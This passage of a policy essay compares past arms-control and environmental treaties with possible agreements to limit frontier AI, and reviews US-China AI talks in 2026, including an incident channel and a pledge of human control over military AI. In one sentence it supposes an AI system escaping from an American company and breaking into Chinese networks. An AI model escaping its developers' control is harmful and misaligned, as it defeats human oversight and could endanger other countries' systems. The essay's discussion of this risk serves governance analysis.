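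A treaty with no end date can also fail. Scher and colleagues note that in 2019 the United States left one such treaty, the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of cheating, and that Russia later announced it would no longer comply.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds that none of the past weapons and environmental treaties examined sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly cover the withdrawal of a single country. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the UN still does not recognise the withdrawal. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. A country that wanted to leave early would have to give four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken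 to build a frontier data centre. This would give its rivals time to respond before an outsider caught up.

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits at first, then gradually abandoned them as American sanctions tightened. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month.

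Inspectors have not returned to those sites since, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. They also have not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

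While the deal lasted, it secured compliance with the terms its inspectors checked. It failed because a new American president thought those terms were too weak and withdrew, which good verification can't prevent. AI agreements would face the same risk at every election, unless leaving would clearly hurt the country that left.

### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Lessons for COP30* credits it with eliminating 98% of these substances. A few large companies made most of them, and the biggest, DuPont, came to support international limits as it developed substitutes. With substitutes available, people could keep buying refrigerators and spray cans. Members restricted trade with countries that didn't join, gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply, and set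 up a fund to pay those countries' costs of complying. The protocol therefore deprived people of few benefits and gave the countries that wrote it little lasting privilege.

Scientists can also detect violations by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Data from monitoring stations showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

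But ozone depletion was an unusually easy problem. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* notes that some researchers call it "benign" for the European Community, meaning that its members wanted much the same thing. Nobody hoped to gain global dominance by producing more ozone-depleting chemicals. Climate change might be a better comparison for AI, because the restricted activity is valuable and countries can gain by cheating. Climate agreements have achieved far less than the ozone agreements did.

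### What shared science projects deliver

People who want governments to build AGI together often point to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Members pay into a central budget, now more than 1 billion Swiss francs a year, and the laboratory's managers decide how to spend it. The accelerator for CERN's Large Hadron Collider went about 18% over budget. It started in 2008, three years late, and a breakdown then stopped it for more than a year. Physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

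ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has gone much worse. In 2006, the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and India signed the agreement to build it, expecting construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to start in 2016. By 2024 the cost had passed €20 billion, and managers did not expect research to begin until 2034.

Members of ITER contribute mostly parts instead of cash, because each wants its own industry to learn how to make them. Factories on different continents make pieces that have to fit together precisely, and in 2022 engineers found that some sections of the reactor vessel did not. A fusion reactor is also harder to engineer than a particle collider, so contributing parts explains only some of the difference. Still, ITER's experience is a reason to prefer MacAskill's plan, in which governments buy shares and hire one company,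 over a project that gives every member a piece of the work.

Even a three-year delay like CERN's would be serious for an AGI project with a close rival. ITER's delays have done limited harm because private companies are free to build their own fusion reactors. If a joint AGI project were the only one allowed, everyone would have to wait for it. A delay caused by badly fitting parts does not make anyone safer, though supporters of a slowdown might welcome the wait.

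CERN and ITER provide little evidence about the abuse of power. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, and its discoveries in particle physics don't help anyone overthrow a government. ITER does show that the United States, China and Russia can keep working together through serious quarrels, at least on something with no immediate military value.

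### Which features of success does AI have?

Agreements seem more likely to succeed when few suppliers control the technology, violations are visible, substitutes are cheap and everyone gains from restraint. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Agreement | Few suppliers | Visible violations | Cheap substitutes | Shared gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Apparently | No | No | Disputed | Never adopted |
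| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Partly | For allies under American protection | Partly | Fewer nuclear states than feared |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | Partly | Yes | Large-scale cheating |
| New START | Yes | Yes, until inspections stopped | No | Yes | Worked, then expired |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near-complete success |

These cases can prove very little. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, so five agreements cannot separate their effects. The five agreements are also famous, and the typical treaty does worse. *Lessons for COP30* cites a 2022 analysis which found that most treaties had not produced their intended effects. Countries tend to sign treaties they already want to keep, so even the successes are hard to interpret. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear period is a single observation, which one large shock could have changed.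 *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and concludes that the comparison can supply concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas even where the two technologies differ.

Advanced AI chips have few suppliers for now, but this may not last. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* points out that the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei within a year of the United States tightening its controls. Algorithms and skilled people are also much more widely spread than enriched uranium ever was.

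Violations of an AI treaty would be partly visible. Large data centres are easier to find than biological weapons laboratories, but inspectors still lack proven ways of checking what the chips inside are used for. If dangerous AI came to need far fewer chips, violations would become harder to detect, as they are under the Biological Weapons Convention.

Weaker AI can provide some of the benefits of superintelligence, but there is no obvious substitute for its military value. Countries under American protection could do without their own nuclear weapons, and smaller countries might accept a promise of access to someone else's AGI. But nobody could offer such protection to the United States or China. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are much less valuable once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

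Everyone would gain from avoiding a loss of control over AI, but governments disagree about how likely it is. When they negotiated over ozone and nuclear weapons, they already knew about the Antarctic ozone hole and the destruction of Hiroshima. The case that superintelligence is dangerous still rests mostly on argument, so a serious accident might make governments more willing to cooperate. An accident would not guarantee an agreement, however, as the Baruch Plan failed only 16 months after the bombing of Hiroshima.

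## Are the leading governments willing to coordinate?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit how capable AI becomes or how fast companies develop it. Both governments want people to stay in control of AI, but they disagree about who should write the rules, and the United States keeps tightening its limits on China's access to chips.

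### The September agreement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. It went badly, partly because the delegations had different expertise. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Two years later, after President Trump visited Beijing, China announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI, Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported.

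The two governments settled some of the details during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Each published its own account, the United States in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American version | Chinese version |
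|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of "SI" | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel between the governments | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |

The U.S.-China "super intelligence" dialogue is about AI in general, so its American name is misleading. Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. The White House announced that both sides would use the term, but China's text still calls the technology AI. Neither government has begun negotiating a treaty on superintelligence.

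If an AI system escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese networks, a quick warning through the incident channel might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. But neither government has announced what counts as an incident. In remarks published on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave no date for the channel to open, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). It was also unclear who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

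Governments may hesitate to use the channel because they would have to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival. A government with a secret project would keep quiet about it. The channel could prevent some misunderstandings but could not replace inspections.

### What the November meeting added

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he instead announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". These promises differ slightly, since a small drone strike is a military decision but perhaps not a major action. The Reuters report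 of his remarks, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention any exchange of testing methods.

China's summary of the meeting is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The summary does not mention military decisions. Such summaries are selective, so the omission does not show that China disputes Bessent's account. But nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

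The military promise is worth having, because an automated exchange of attacks could escalate before anyone understood it. It also goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it would be hard to check, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within two seconds is still technically involved. And even if both countries kept the promise, companies could keep training more powerful systems as fast as they liked.

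### Pressure to compete

The Trump administration talks about AI mainly as a contest. In June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Even when he agreed to the incident channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

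His government also opposes giving international bodies power over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by such bodies. A year later he supported the new dialogue with China but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Trump, in Shenzhen, again opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. These statements are strong evidence against US support for a joint project or a worldwide halt. They do not strictly rule out a deal that the two governments enforce themselves.

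China has not endorsed a slowdown either. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other American executives called for one in September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as People's Daily's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported. The next day Guo was more conciliatory, though he still wanted development to continue. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework.

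The sharpest dispute is over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the two countries' fragile détente. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. He may be right, because neither side gives up much under that agreement. But the effect of a limit on AI development would depend partly on how many chips each country had. China would probably ask for looser chip controls in return for accepting a limit, and Washington regards those controls as the basis of its lead.

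Each side also describes the other as the weaker one. Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for talks because it fears Beijing is gaining the upper hand. If each government believes the other is weaker, neither has much reason to make concessions. Both may be more worried in private.

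### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Public statements by the two countries give some support to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is largely American. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. By contrast, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026).

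Official statements are weak evidence, however. A government racing in secret would say the same things, as the Soviet Union did about biological weapons. Chinese commentators who boast about gaining the upper hand clearly think there is a race of some kind. Anthropic's evidence of heavy investment and growing secrecy also suggests a race. It doesn't matter much where the idea of a race came from, since it could have started in America and still be true.

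Most of this evidence is consistent with China competing hard for customers, chips and influence without having made superintelligence a national goal. Rendall and colleagues conclude only that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". A shortage of chips might explain some of that restraint. If so, the restraint could weaken as Chinese chip factories improve.

China's aims affect which agreements it might accept. If it is not trying to build superintelligence, it would give up little under a narrow ban on superintelligence, and much less than under a treaty that restricted ordinary AI training and opened its data centres to foreign inspectors. American officials who assume that China will race regardless may therefore be overlooking the least demanding deal available. But they would still need a way to check that China was complying, and the current talks have not produced one.

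### Efforts beyond Washington and Beijing

China wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that Guo, when asked whether China's dialogue with the United States was enough, said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but supported the UN's role as the "main channel". In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. The panel summarises evidence on non-military AI without telling governments what to do. It could help governments agree on how dangerous AI is, but it has no power to impose restrictions.

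China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Mao described the aim of this and similar Chinese efforts as an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment for AI development". That sounds more like a demand for access to AI than a plan to limit it. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, which may want cheap models and computing power more than a slowdown.

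Britain is trying a different forum, the G20 group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote as chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but the US government has already asked the group not to govern AI. Britain might still get agreement on general principles, particularly on human control, which both Trump and Xi say they support.

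### Would voters support a halt?

Public opinion could make governments more willing to act. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is "proven safe and controllable". Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

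The wording probably helps to explain the large majority. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI as soon as it is safe, and few people would choose an unsafe version. Fewer might support stopping if the question said that China would carry on or that medical advances would come later. The survey also covered only Americans, so it cannot show the consent of most of the world, which Haggstrom demands. It suggests that an American president who negotiated limits would not have to persuade a hostile public, though Trump has not treated this as a reason to slow down.

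### Do small steps lead to bigger ones?

The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Officials might also learn from regular meetings whom to call and which risks the other side takes seriously. This could matter a good deal if the race is a trust dilemma, where each side mainly needs reassurance about the other.

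Washington also has selfish reasons to keep talking. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argue that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That could keep the dialogue going when relations are bad, but it could also make China reluctant to reveal much. A government that discovered its rival was closer than expected might also speed up its own AI development.

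Some people compare the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which has a mixed history. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. The hotline may not have led to the treaty, because the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments the year before and may better explain both agreements. The treaty also allowed underground tests. Once radioactive fallout from new tests had largely stopped, the public had less reason to demand a complete ban, and countries did not sign one until 1996. A modest agreement can therefore build trust but also reduce the pressure for a stronger one.

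Steps are most likely to lead to further coordination when each side can see the other carrying them out. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions builds little trust, because neither government can tell whether the other is keeping it. Testing the same model together would be more useful, because the two countries would have to agree on what makes a model dangerous, and a verified slowdown would need the same definition. A short pause at a few large data centres, with inspectors present, would show whether each government could accept any limit.

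Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Six months after they agreed to start a dialogue, the incident channel still had no opening date. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that forecast is right, a cautious series of small steps could finish too late even if every step succeeds.
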